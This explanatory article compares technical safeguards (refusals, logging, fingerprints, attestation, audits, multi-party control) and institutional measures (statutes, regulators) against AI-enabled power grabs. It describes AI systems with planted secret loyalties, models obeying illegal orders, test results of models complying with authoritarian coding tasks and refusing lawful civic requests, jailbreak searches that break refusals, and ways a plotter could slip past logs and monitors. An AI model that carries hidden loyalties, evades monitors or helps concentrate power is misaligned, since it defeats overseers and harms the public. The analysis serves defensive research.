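# Choosing between technical and institutional work against AI-enabled power grabs

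## What an AI-enabled power grab is and the two kinds of work against it

An AI-enabled power grab is an attempt by one person or a small group to gain illegitimate control of a state, or of some other dominant power, using AI to do work that once needed many cooperating people. Clear cases would be a general sending robots instead of battalions to surround a parliament, or a president replacing reluctant civil servants with software that carries out every order. Much of the discussion starts from *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research institute Forethought. Efforts to prevent such power grabs include technical work on building safeguards into AI systems and institutional work on laws, contracts and oversight.

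Much of the definition depends on the word "illegitimate", because people also gain great power by winning elections or selling better products. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, suggests some questions for judging legitimacy. Did the power-seeker use methods that people widely recognise as fair, or did they use fraud, coercion and evasion of constitutional limits? Can courts, elections and a free press still check the power afterwards? Did the power-seeker act openly? The answers can conflict, as when a president gains emergency powers openly and by a lawful vote, then uses them to postpone every election that could remove him.

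A power grab is narrower than what researchers call extreme power concentration. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* treats power grabs as one route to a world in which a handful of people make all the important decisions. Such a world could also arise if a few owners of AI grew rich enough to bypass governments, or if most people lost the ability to understand events and act together. Seizing one government would not be enough to create it. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* likewise reserves "extreme" for cases in which AI lets a few actors disempower a majority of people and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse the result.

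In a power grab, a person directs the AI systems, unlike in an AI takeover, where the systems seize power for themselves. Forethought argues that solving alignment, which means getting AI systems to reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, would not remove the risk of a power grab, because a developer who can align a system to the public good can also align it to one person. If alignment fails and nobody notices, a plotter could still use the misaligned systems to stage a coup and lose power to them later.

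### Why coups have needed so many people

A common classification separates military coups, in which officers use troops to overthrow a government, from executive coups or self-coups, in which a sitting leader removes the checks on their own office. According to figures Forethought cites, more than 200 coups by force or the threat of force succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Militaries in mature democracies have rarely even attempted a coup.

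In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk research, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how military coups work. Few soldiers want to fight their own army, so most will side with whoever they expect to win, and the plotter tries to make victory look already settled. The plotter takes the radio station, announces that the senior generals support the coup, and occupies some important buildings. When nobody visibly resists, others conclude that the coup has succeeded. Sometimes the plotter calls the top commanders into one room and tells them that they have all agreed, and nobody objects. A tenth of the army can be enough if the rest have no safe way to find out what their colleagues think.

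A coup takes fewer active supporters than one might guess, but it still takes other people at every step. The plotter's own battalions have to move, the other battalions have to stand aside, and afterwards people have to keep the country running. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic government because so many parts of society were dissatisfied with its rule.

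A self-coup is slower. The leader fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the laws piece by piece, often against determined opposition. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. Along the way, the leader depends on a broad coalition and has to justify their actions to it, which rules out the most brazen moves, at least early on.

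All these people can refuse orders or resist in less dramatic ways. *Extreme power concentration*, a research map posted on the forum LessWrong, mentions soldiers who could disobey and officials who could "slow-walk" an order. The law sometimes supports them. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) discusses a hypothetical from Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in *Trump v. United States*, in which a president orders SEAL Team Six commandos to kill a political rival. Even if the president is immune for giving the order, the commandos have a legal duty to refuse it and face criminal punishment if they obey.

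This reasoning fails if machines replace the commandos, because nobody can threaten software with prison. Whether software carries out the order depends on how it was designed and trained. The same is true if machines replace tax inspectors, police analysts, censors or election commission staff. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak. Leaders of a project that size have to persuade many people that the work is at least acceptable, but a leader with an AI workforce can skip that step.

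The plotter does not need to control every machine. When the host of AXRP suggested that a varied population of AI systems would be harder to turn than a uniform one, Davidson answered that 10% could be enough if the other 90% defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. A military robot that stands aside during a coup therefore helps the plotter, even though inaction sounds like the cautious setting.

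How soon an AI-enabled power grab could happen is much less certain than the logic behind the concern. Forethought is concerned with AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion, cyber attack and similar skills. In April 2025 it described such systems as far beyond those then in use, but plausible within five or ten years. No AI-enabled power grab has happened yet, so the case rests on the history of ordinary coups and a forecast about technology.

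### Three risk factors

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three changes that advanced AI could bring, any of which would make a coup easier. They call these singular loyalties, secret loyalties and exclusive access.

An AI workforce has a **singular loyalty** when its developers have openly built it to obey one leader or a small group. "Loyalty" here refers to what the system does when instructions conflict, not to feelings. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military facing tension with a rival power buys robots to replace human soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey his orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority if they conflict, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order that helps him stage a coup.

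Military robots could end up obeying unlawful orders even if nobody is plotting a power grab when they enter service. Leaders like obedient staff for ordinary reasons, and a crisis leaves little time to argue about edge cases. The right behaviour is also hard to specify. For example, it is unclear what a military robot should do when a president and a supreme court each declare the other's orders unlawful. Forethought nevertheless expects real pressure for lawful systems, above all in armies and governments, where scrutiny is heaviest. Davidson told AXRP he worries that current law might permit a military to program its robots simply to follow the commander-in-chief.

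A **secret loyalty** is a hidden disposition, deliberately put into a model, to advance one person's or group's interests. Like a human spy, the model does its official job well while serving someone else. Researchers have already built small demonstrations, known as sleeper agents, that conceal their trained goal until a chosen moment. Forethought judged in 2025 that this sort of deception was still basic and easy to uncover, and that putting it into a prominent model would take so much technical work that colleagues would notice. But if an executive's engineers were themselves AI systems, there would be no colleagues to notice. The executive could tell the current systems to plant the loyalty in the next generation, which would plant it in the one after, until a descendant was deployed in the army.

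Forethought illustrates the danger with a fictional scenario set in 2030, in a US government programme called Project Prometheus. Its director, Nathan Reeves, replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Because he fears what the Pentagon will do with the technology, he has these systems build a hidden loyalty to him into every later system. Outside testers miss it because no other organisation has tools as good as the project's. The military deploys large numbers of drones and tanks that run on the later systems. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders them to surround the White House.

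**Exclusive access** is dangerous because a few people would have far better AI than everyone else, even if no government or army has automated its staff. Forethought expects rising costs to reduce the number of leading developers, and thinks a government might merge them into one project for security reasons. Access could also narrow within a company, which might bar most employees from its most dangerous models while the chief executive, citing productivity, keeps unrestricted and unmonitored use.

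In the scenario closest to Singh's account of coups, the army is still made up of people, but most of them rely on the same AI adviser. A group of high-ranking officials, including the few officers cleared to use the most advanced hacking tools, comes to believe that the civilian government will ruin national security. They hack the adviser and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and is already over, something earlier plotters needed the radio station to do.

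The factors also reinforce one another. The Prometheus story depends on all three: open loyalty among the AI researchers, hidden loyalty in the systems they build, and a lead large enough to defeat the testers. A secretly loyal system can create exclusive access by performing badly for everyone except the person it serves.

### Who might try

The literature focuses mainly on heads of AI companies and projects, heads of state, and senior military officials. They are insiders, meaning people with legitimate access to the systems of an AI developer or a government. A head of state can openly demand obedient machines, since commanding the armed forces is often part of the job. A military official might control deployed weapons or have clearance for tools that few others are allowed to use.

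Forethought describes different routes to power for company leaders, who have no troops to start with. One is a secret loyalty in AI systems, which would most likely benefit the leader of an AI project, though it could also benefit government officials, senior employees or foreign adversaries. Another is to build industrial power. In one scenario, a company automates its own research and then the rest of its workforce, raises trillions of dollars, and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government moves to break up the monopoly, the chief executive has the robots manufacture an army of tiny drones to neutralise key officials.

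### Two kinds of work against it

An engineering measure is a safeguard built into an AI system or into the systems that train and run it. Examples include a model's refusal of a forbidden request, an alignment audit (an investigation of whether a model has hidden objectives), and attestation, which gives an outside party technical proof that a particular, unaltered model is running. A researcher might plant a hidden loyalty in a small test model and check whether colleagues can find it. A security engineer at an AI company might change permissions so that nobody, including the chief executive, can open a model without its guardrails unless a second person approves.

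Institutional measures work through people and rules, such as laws, courts, oversight bodies, company governance, contracts and norms. For example, a defence ministry official might write a rule requiring the army to buy AI from several independent developers, so that one compromised supplier cannot hand over control of the whole force. An aide to a legislative committee might draft legal protection for AI company employees who report wrongdoing.

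Whether work is technical or institutional depends on whether the safeguard works through technology or institutions, and has little to do with the worker's training or employer. A computer scientist who explains audit results to a parliamentary committee is doing institutional work. A lawyer who writes thousands of test cases to find out when a model will help with an illegal order is doing technical work. Both kinds of work happen in companies and governments.

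Some projects are both technical and institutional. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in sensitive posts, especially in government, should serve their users loyally but refuse to break a core set of laws for them. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which weigh the law like any other consideration and break it when that serves the boss. Developers would have to train agents to refuse, and the legal work is just as unfinished, because today's law places duties on persons and an AI agent is not one. The paper would therefore make agents "legal actors" that bear duties without necessarily having rights. To enforce this, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress could fund government AI agents only if an agency first shows, through a specified evaluation, that they follow the law.

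Writing and applying a model specification, the document that sets out how a developer wants its model to behave, also involves both kinds of work. Deciding what the specification should require in a constitutional crisis takes legal and political judgement, while getting the model to comply takes engineering. In Claude's constitution, which is one such document, Anthropic asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have historically needed, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks. This is meant to restore a check that is lost when AI replaces people who could have refused to take part.

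Procurement terms, the conditions in a contract under which a government buys AI, can also require both institutional work to negotiate them and technical work to build audits that would catch violations. A contract might require the developer to admit outside auditors and might limit what officials may do with the product, and neither side can rewrite it alone.

A person who wants to reduce the risk could take any of these jobs. The best choice depends on marginal value, which is how much one more person's work, or one more dollar, reduces the risk. Both the number of people already in each job and what their work can achieve against a determined president or chief executive affect this value.

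## How engineering measures work and how well they hold

Most technical work against AI-enabled power grabs goes into four kinds of safeguard: models that refuse to help, records of how people use the models, checks for tampering, and rules that block dangerous actions until several people approve them. These safeguards act at different times. A refusal can stop a plotter when they ask for help. A record helps only if someone reads it soon enough to act, and a tampering check may have to catch a change that an engineer made a year before anyone tried to exploit it.

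### Refusals and law-following AI

The developer writes down what the model should refuse in a model specification, gathers example requests, and trains the model until its answers match the specification. After release, the model responds to each request with help, partial help or a refusal, taking into account the conversation so far and any standing instructions from the company that deployed it. Nobody has to monitor these exchanges, so the safeguard costs little to run on millions of requests.

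Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules relevant to concentration of power. Anthropic's constitution, as described above, asks Claude to refuse to help with an illegitimate power grab even when Anthropic makes the request. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes preventing serious harm among its general goals. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that the company does not want AI "whose benefits or control are concentrated in the hands of a few", but this is a statement about access and does not tell a model how to respond if a general asks for help seizing power. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI also says its models should not erode civic participation.

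To apply either rule, the model has to recognise a power grab, and a single session rarely contains enough information for that. Suppose a defence minister is preparing a self-coup. One aide asks a model for a list of officers due for transfer, another asks for a new guard rota for the parliament building, and a third asks for a press notice about planned telephone maintenance. Each request is ordinary on its own, and only the combination would reveal the plot. Separate users' conversations normally share no memory, so the model does not receive the requests together.

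Models also miss an authoritarian purpose when it is in plain view. In March 2026, *The Dictatorship Eval*, by Andrew Hall of the newsletter Free Systems, tested five models on 138 scenarios drawn from historical authoritarian playbooks, at six levels of difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, while Grok 4 went along with half of them and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. At the hardest level, Hall asked for a routine coding job inside a software project whose files made the authoritarian aim obvious, and all five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for. Opus 4.6 added logging to a system that gave worse answers to users it had marked as critics of the company.

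Hall had language models score the answers and had not yet checked a sample against human raters, so the exact percentages are provisional. But the drop from near-total resistance to near-total compliance is probably too large for scoring errors to explain. He also gives the case against more refusals. A request to "streamline content moderation workflows" could be legitimate administration or part of a censorship system. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to honest officials and would let a private company overrule an elected government. Hall proposes that models should at least be able to recognise what they are building, and that laws and contracts should determine what they do about it.

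Law-following AI gives the model a firmer standard than "legitimate", because legislatures and courts have already written much of it down. The standard is harder to apply when an order has an apparent justification but the model predicts that a court would strike it down. The funder Longview Philanthropy describes this problem in its 2026 *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*. If the model refuses, it enforces its own forecast of a ruling that no judge has made, but if it obeys, the plotter only needs competent legal drafting, which AI can supply.

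Other orders are lawful when given but become dangerous later, such as an instruction to merge the police and tax databases a year before an election. As a middle course, the agent could pause and ask a court or an inspector for confirmation. Longview Philanthropy also wants someone to design channels through which government AI could report illegal requests. But pausing is a disadvantage in a war, and during a coup inaction can help the plotter.

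To teach a model when to refuse an order, a lawyer and an engineer might take one example, such as cancelling a batch of voter registrations, and write forty versions of it: with and without a court ruling, during an emergency, signed by the wrong official, citing a repealed statute. They agree on the right response to each, train the model on some versions, and keep the rest for testing. They spend much of their time reducing false refusals, because a model that blocks routine registration work will not stay in service for long.

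### What tests of refusal have found

Free Systems reported that Anthropic was using Hall's scenarios, under the name "Undermining liberal democracy", to train and evaluate Claude Opus 4.8, and that the new model did better than its predecessors. Training on a test makes its score harder to interpret, since the model may have learned the scenarios without learning the principle behind them. Hall wants new scenarios that developers cannot see in advance.

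*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) adapted his material into 96 requests, twelve in each of eight categories: election manipulation, press censorship, military coups, mass surveillance, suppression of opponents, personality cults, democratic erosion and ethnic persecution. It tested ten models: four from American developers, four from Chinese developers, and two small models whose weights anyone can download. For a fair comparison with other harmful requests, such as requests for help with hacking, it paired 58 of the 96 with non-political requests of similar severity.

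The Chinese-developed models refused 88.8% of those 58 requests in English, and the American ones refused 64.7%. Two American models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash, account for the whole gap, and the other two average the same 88.8% as the Chinese group, so the gap shouldn't be read as a national difference. Liu and colleagues also found that the gap was 18.4 percentage points wider for political requests than for other harmful ones, but randomly shuffling the country labels among the eight models produces a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time.

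A refusal also has to hold when a user tries again. Liu and colleagues tested this on a separate set of 144 authoritarian requests, using an automated search that reworded each refused request up to 64 times while keeping its meaning. The table shows the refusal rates beside the share of refusals that the search overcame. The two measures come from different sets of requests, and the researchers call the search results preliminary.

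| Model | Refused, of 58 requests (English) | Refusals broken, English | Refusals broken, Chinese | Refusals broken, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 81.4% | 91.1% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.7% | 63.6% | 60.4% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.9% | 8.3% | 31.9% | 17.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.7% | 15.6% | 38.0% | 34.6% |
| Doubao | 96.6% | 69.4% | 83.3% | 86.6% |
| DeepSeek | 79.3% | 87.5% | 57.6% | 26.6% |
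| Qwen3.8 Max | 87.9% | 67.6% | 38.5% | 50.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.4% | 73.6% | 84.4% | 77.1% |

A model's refusal rate is a poor guide to how well its refusals hold. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 refuse at almost the same rate, yet the search broke nearly two thirds of GPT-5.5's English refusals and one in twelve of Claude's. The language in which refusals are weakest also varies by model. Claude's refusals gave way almost four times as often in Chinese as in English, while DeepSeek's held far better in French than in English. Someone planning to seize a government could make 64 attempts and translate their requests, so refusals from most of these models would delay them but change the outcome little.

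Refusals can also obstruct people who would resist a power grab. Liu and colleagues wrote 216 lawful, peaceful requests from ordinary citizens and changed only the place names between versions. Some asked for help organising a petition, strike or protest, and others for help with an essay or opinion piece. Chinese-developed models refused 86.1% of the requests when the place was in China, 24.0% when it was in another country and 28.5% when it was fictional. Kimi, for example, planned a petition for a Canadian city but declined to do the same for Chinese cities. American models refused 22.9% of the requests about China and none about other countries. The Chinese-developed models also deflected, for instance by sending the user to official channels, in 23% of their political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. An audit that counted only open refusals would miss many of these cases.

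A July 2026 study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, supports the same conclusion. *An Export We Don't Want* found that models refused 34% of requests for politically critical material about countries that punish criticism of the authorities, compared with 14% for countries that do not. An assistant that will not help people organise leaves a coup's opponents more isolated, which helps the plotters.

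In a study published in October 2026, Martorell and colleagues tested much milder requests, in which a user might want a promotion that displaces the person above them or a licence that a competitor now holds. They created 576 requests of three kinds. In "self-empowerment" requests, the user gains power and nobody loses any. In "disempowerment" requests, somebody loses power and the user gains none. In "power grabbing" requests, the user takes power from someone else. None of these named a method, so a model could not object to the means. Another 192 requests shifted no power but tended to draw refusals for other reasons. The researchers sent all 768 to 24 models, half from American and half from Chinese developers, and used another model as the judge.

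The models refused 3.1% of the self-empowerment requests, 14.5% of the disempowerment requests and 23.6% of the power-grabbing requests, compared with 20.3% of the requests that shifted no power. The order of the three kinds was the same for all 24 models. Refusals of power grabbing rose from 13.8% when one person stood to lose power to 41.3% when a whole society did. Nobody can say what the right rates would be, since these are mostly things people may legitimately want. The rise suggests that current models already respond to the scale of what a user is trying to take, which makes it more informative than the level. They respond much less to who the user is. Whether the user was a newcomer or already dominant made no detectable difference within any one kind of request, and only a modest one when the researchers pooled all three. This is a weakness if the people most likely to attempt a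 power grab are presidents and chief executives.

Martorell and colleagues found no clear effect of the developer's country on how often models refused, though the estimate leaned towards more refusals from Chinese models. Models from both countries were somewhat more likely to help take power from the American side than from the Chinese side, but the raw rates differed by less than two percentage points. Average refusal rates differed across the eight languages by at most five points for any kind of request. Individual models varied more, in different directions. When power was at stake, requests from users who said they were AI agents had about twice the odds of refusal. This might help in a government staffed by agents, although an agent could pose as a human.

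The study sent single messages to models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and an early check on eight models suggested that reasoning lowers refusal. The requests also left out illegal means. So neither this study nor Liu and colleagues' measured whether a model refuses an unlawful order from someone entitled to give orders, which is what law-following AI is supposed to do.

### Logging and later review

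Logs let reviewers compare separate sessions, so they can reveal misuse that a model's refusals miss. For each session, the system records who made the request, which version of the model answered, which tools it used and what it produced. An automated monitor scores the entries, and people read the ones that score highest. They can then suspend an account, alert a board or hand the record to an investigator. Even if nobody reads an entry in time, a plotter has to consider that it may later be used as evidence in court.

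Whether monitoring catches a plotter can depend on how reviewers sort the flags, as in this invented example. Suppose a developer's staff and AI agents run a million sessions a day, and the monitor wrongly flags one harmless session in a thousand. At ten minutes each, reviewing those 1,000 false alarms takes 167 hours a day, or about 21 people working full time. Now suppose a plotter spreads the work over 200 sessions that look almost innocent, each with a 2% chance of a flag. About four will be flagged, and a tired reviewer who sees those four among a thousand others will probably dismiss them. If the system groups flags by person, the plotter is much easier to spot, because an honest employee with 200 sessions gets 0.2 flags on average, and fewer than one in 10,000 would get four. Grouping stops helping if the plotter can borrow colleagues' accounts, or if AI agents do the work under a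 shared one.

The most important sessions to log are those inside the developer. Customers usually get a model with its guardrails attached, but some staff may be able to open versions without guardrails, start training runs or copy the weights, which are the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Logs that cover only chats would miss most of this activity. Logging also needs to cover training jobs and file access, and it needs to include every employee's account, including the chief executive's.

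Logging fails when the people under review control the logs. An administrator can switch recording off or choose friendly reviewers, and whether anyone can stop that depends on who has the power to order it. Logs also miss any use of a stolen copy of the weights on someone else's computers. Engineers can at least make deletions visible by sending copies of the logs to an outside body, or by linking each entry to the one before it with a fingerprint (described below) so that a missing entry breaks the chain.

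A full record of what everyone asks an AI system would also help a government that wants to find its critics. Longview Philanthropy suggests requiring agencies to keep chat logs and agent traces (step-by-step records of what an AI agent did) as official records, with limits on their use and judicial control over access.

Building such systems is mostly unglamorous work. Engineers decide which events to record and write the rules on who may read what. They ask colleagues to act out a plot to see whether the monitor detects it, and they adjust the monitor when it sends reviewers too many false alarms about harmless activity, such as testing spreadsheets.

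### Separated duties, fingerprints, attestation and audits

A secret loyalty gets into a model during training or through a later change to its weights. Integrity measures protect the model from training through deployment, and the simplest is to divide the work. One engineer proposes a change to the training data or code, a second reviews it and a third launches the run, while a system outside their control records everything that went in. Planting a loyalty then takes either collusion or a change subtle enough to pass review. Dividing the work gives little protection if AI systems fill all three roles and answer to the same director, as in Forethought's Project Prometheus scenario. For review to work in that case, the reviewing system would have to answer to somebody else.

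After training, a fingerprint can show whether anyone has altered the model. A hash function makes the fingerprint by turning a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one letter changes the whole string. Under SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the string for "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the string for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint.

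Suppose auditors finish testing a military model in March. They compute a fingerprint of its weights and send it to a registry that neither the developer nor the army controls. In June, a technician at an army base computes the fingerprint of the file on the base's server. If the two fingerprints match, the base has exactly the file that the auditors tested. If someone has changed even one of the model's billions of weights since the audit, the fingerprints will differ and the technician should not load the file.

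The match proves only that the two files are the same. If an engineer planted a loyalty in January, before the audit, the auditors tested a compromised file, and every later copy will match it. A mismatch does not reveal what changed, because honest updates and hostile edits both produce one. Anyone who can rewrite the registry can make any file match. The check also covers only a file on a disk, so the base could be running a different model, or giving the right one secret instructions with every request.

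Attestation deals with this last gap. When the computer starts, a protected part of the chip computes fingerprints of the programs and weights it loads, and signs the list with a secret key the manufacturer built into the hardware. An outside inspector checks the signature and compares the list with the registry. If the standing instructions are on the list, the inspector can check those too. The inspector then knows what is running without trusting the operator, but must trust the chip's maker and assume that nobody with physical access has extracted the key. Attestation is no better than a plain fingerprint at finding a loyalty the model had from the start.

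Alignment audits are meant to find hidden loyalties. The investigators receive the model and, if the developer agrees, its training data and the code that trained it. They put the model in many staged situations, examine its internal activity, and search the data for examples that would teach it to favour someone. They then either describe a hidden objective or report that they found none. A clean report is weaker evidence than it sounds, because researchers have already demonstrated hidden loyalties that some audits miss, as Kwon and colleagues point out in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*.

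A clean audit report is stronger evidence when the auditors are more likely to catch a real loyalty. Suppose there is a 5% chance before the audit that the model has one. If the auditors catch 80% of loyalties, a clean report lowers the chance to about 1%. If they catch only 20%, it lowers the chance to about 4%. The catch rate is hard to know in advance. Researchers can estimate it by planting loyalties in test models and counting how many the auditors find without being told which models are compromised. But a plotter with better AI than the auditors could hide a loyalty more skilfully than the researchers did.

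Kwon and colleagues argue that secret loyalties are the part of the problem that most needs technical researchers. Public scrutiny, competition and regulation can deal with a loyalty that a developer writes openly into its model specification, but a secret loyalty is meant to escape those checks. They also argue that a secretly loyal model has to favour somebody in particular, so an auditor can look for a specific beneficiary, which is easier than looking for any sort of misbehaviour. In one known case, a deployed model regularly consulted a particular individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

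In Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues propose building models with known loyalties for others to study and measuring how well existing defences work on them. They would test which ways of planting a loyalty are practical, and whether one can survive the training that turns a model into a safety filter. They would also look for ways to detect and remove a loyalty after training. A researcher on this agenda spends most days training small models, running detection methods on them and recording what the methods missed. Security engineers on fingerprints and attestation mostly work on key storage, registries and the software that refuses to load an unlisted file. Longview Philanthropy warns applicants that a state could misuse these systems to control what developers train, since a registry that can block a tampered model can also block one the government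 dislikes.

### Multi-party control

All these checks may still leave one person able to act alone, for example by opening a model without its guardrails or sending new orders to a fleet of drones. A k-of-n rule removes that ability by requiring at least k of n named approvers to agree before the system carries out the action. Software can enforce the rule by counting approvals. A stronger version splits the key that unlocks the weights into n pieces, so that any k pieces rebuild it and fewer than k reveal nothing. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, similarly requires at least three of seven officers to take part before anyone can use that system's master key.

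Take a rule of three out of five, and suppose each approver has a 10% chance of agreeing to a plotter's request, whether out of loyalty, fear or carelessness. If a single approver guarded the action, the plotter would succeed 10% of the time. With five who decide independently, the plotter needs three, four or five willing people:

- exactly three: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081
- exactly four: 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00045
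- all five: 0.1⁵ = 0.00001

The total is 0.00856, or a little under 0.9%. The rule has cut the plotter's chances by a factor of almost twelve.

Now suppose that one boss appoints all five approvers. Nine bosses in ten are honest and pick people who would refuse, while one in ten is in on the plot and picks people who would agree. Each approver still has a 10% chance of saying yes, but all five now give the same answer, so the plotter succeeds 10% of the time, as often as with a single approver. Requiring five approvals out of five, or nine out of nine, would not lower that chance if the same boss appointed everyone.

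The remedy is to keep any one person from appointing enough approvers to carry a vote. Suppose the boss picks two of the five and independent bodies pick the other three, each with a 10% chance of agreeing. A corrupt boss then needs one more vote from those three, and gets it 27% of the time. Averaged over honest and corrupt bosses, the plotter's chance is about 2.8%. Requiring four approvals instead of three cuts that to about 0.3%. The approvers also need separate sources of advice. If all five consult the same AI adviser, anyone who hacks it can sway the whole panel, no matter who appointed the members.

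Stricter approval rules can block legitimate action in an emergency. If each approver is reachable 90% of the time, a three-of-five rule will find enough people 99% of the time, a four-of-five rule 92%, and a five-of-five rule only 59%. Commanders will press for lower thresholds, and for overrides that a plotter could also use. A plotter can also make repeated requests. If the approvers decide afresh each time, a plotter with a 0.9% chance of success per request has about a 35% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty requests, so the system should report every refused request to someone outside the panel.

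Engineers who build these controls spend much of their time looking for ways around them, such as an old backup copy of the weights, a maintenance account that skips the approval screen, or an update tool that can rewrite the controls. They also run drills, because approvers who see forty routine requests a day soon stop reading them.

### What is in use and what is still a proposal

Most commercial models refuse some requests, although the tests above show how unevenly these refusals hold. Developers also assess their own models before release. Anthropic (2026) reported an alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 that covered capacity for sabotage and awareness of being tested, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 describes evaluations of high-stakes misalignment risks. Because developers run these tests on their own models, the tests offer limited protection against the developers'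 own leaders. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's law-following AI, which would give agents legal duties and require an official test before government use, is still a proposal, though ordinary models already decline many illegal requests.

Some integrity tools rely on ordinary technology that nobody has yet built into a safeguard against power grabs. Software publishers have long posted fingerprints so that users can check their downloads, and chip makers sell hardware that can produce signed attestation reports. Longview Philanthropy's 2026 call still listed fingerprints checked against an independent registry, auditable training logs, logs of system use and controls on access to weights among the things it wanted developed. AI companies commonly keep some records of customers' use to catch abuse, but reviewing their own staff through a system that company leaders cannot switch off is much more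 demanding.

Multi-party control has long been used in other fields, including in the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, but its use against AI-enabled power grabs remains mostly a recommendation. Forethought recommends that developers adopt security that holds even against their own senior executives, and that governments prohibit any single person from directing enough military AI systems to stage a coup. It wants both in place before AI systems can give real help to someone plotting a coup.

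## How laws, oversight, company governance and norms work

The people who run an AI company or a government programme can usually switch off the safeguards described above. Institutional measures give other people the power to object. A regulator can fine a developer, a judge can halt a programme, a board can dismiss a chief executive, and an officer can refuse to pass on an order. They still have to find out what is happening and act before a power grab succeeds.

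Legislatures take years to pass laws and courts often take months to decide cases, but a coup may take one night. Laws and audits are therefore most useful during the preparation, when a plotter still has to alter models, fill posts and keep colleagues quiet. Once the coup begins, its outcome depends almost entirely on whether the people who receive the orders obey them.

### Statutes and regulators

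The European Union's AI Act gives regulators stronger powers over general-purpose models than any American state has. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer, run its own tests on a model, and order the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which the act defines to include harm to public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

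A regulator could stretch that definition to cover a hidden loyalty. But the code of practice that several leading developers have signed directs them to four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber attack; and harmful manipulation. A chief executive using an obedient model to take power doesn't clearly fall under any of these. The duties also apply mainly to models that a company puts on the market, so they may not cover a system it keeps for its own use.

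The AI Act bans social scoring and limits live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for serious crimes. Lawmakers postponed stricter duties for other police systems until December 2027, *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026. The act doesn't cover purely military and national security systems, which matter most in a military coup.

Three American states have passed laws aimed at the largest developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. All three use the same basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They cover companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and put the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a plan for managing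 catastrophic risks, follow it, report serious incidents, and not mislead the public about any of this.

| | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | European Commission | Attorney General | Department of Financial Services | Attorney General |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
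| Outside check on compliance | Commission can test models | No required audit | No required audit | Yearly audit from 2028 |

New York's law started out tougher. The bill that lawmakers passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model they judged to carry an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" (MultiState, *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*). Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a complete rewrite. Legislative leaders won some concessions before she signed the act in December, but they agreed to later amendments that would bring it close to California's (Route Fifty, *Hochul signs watered down AI regs*, 2025). The amended version drops the ban on release but keeps the duties to disclose and report (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

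All three state laws rely on the term "catastrophic risk". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight", or by evading the control of its developer or user.

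Forethought's scenario of a chief executive whose robots build tiny drones to neutralise officials meets none of these conditions, because the drones are conventional weapons, act under close human direction and obey their developer perfectly. If they injured 40 people, the incident would also be too small to count. A bloodless seizure of a government would be even further from the definition, since it might injure nobody and destroy nothing.

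These laws mostly don't apply to governments either. New York and Illinois both exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk. Illinois also defines a developer as a person or nongovernmental organisation, so an army that trained its own model would apparently have no duties under the act.

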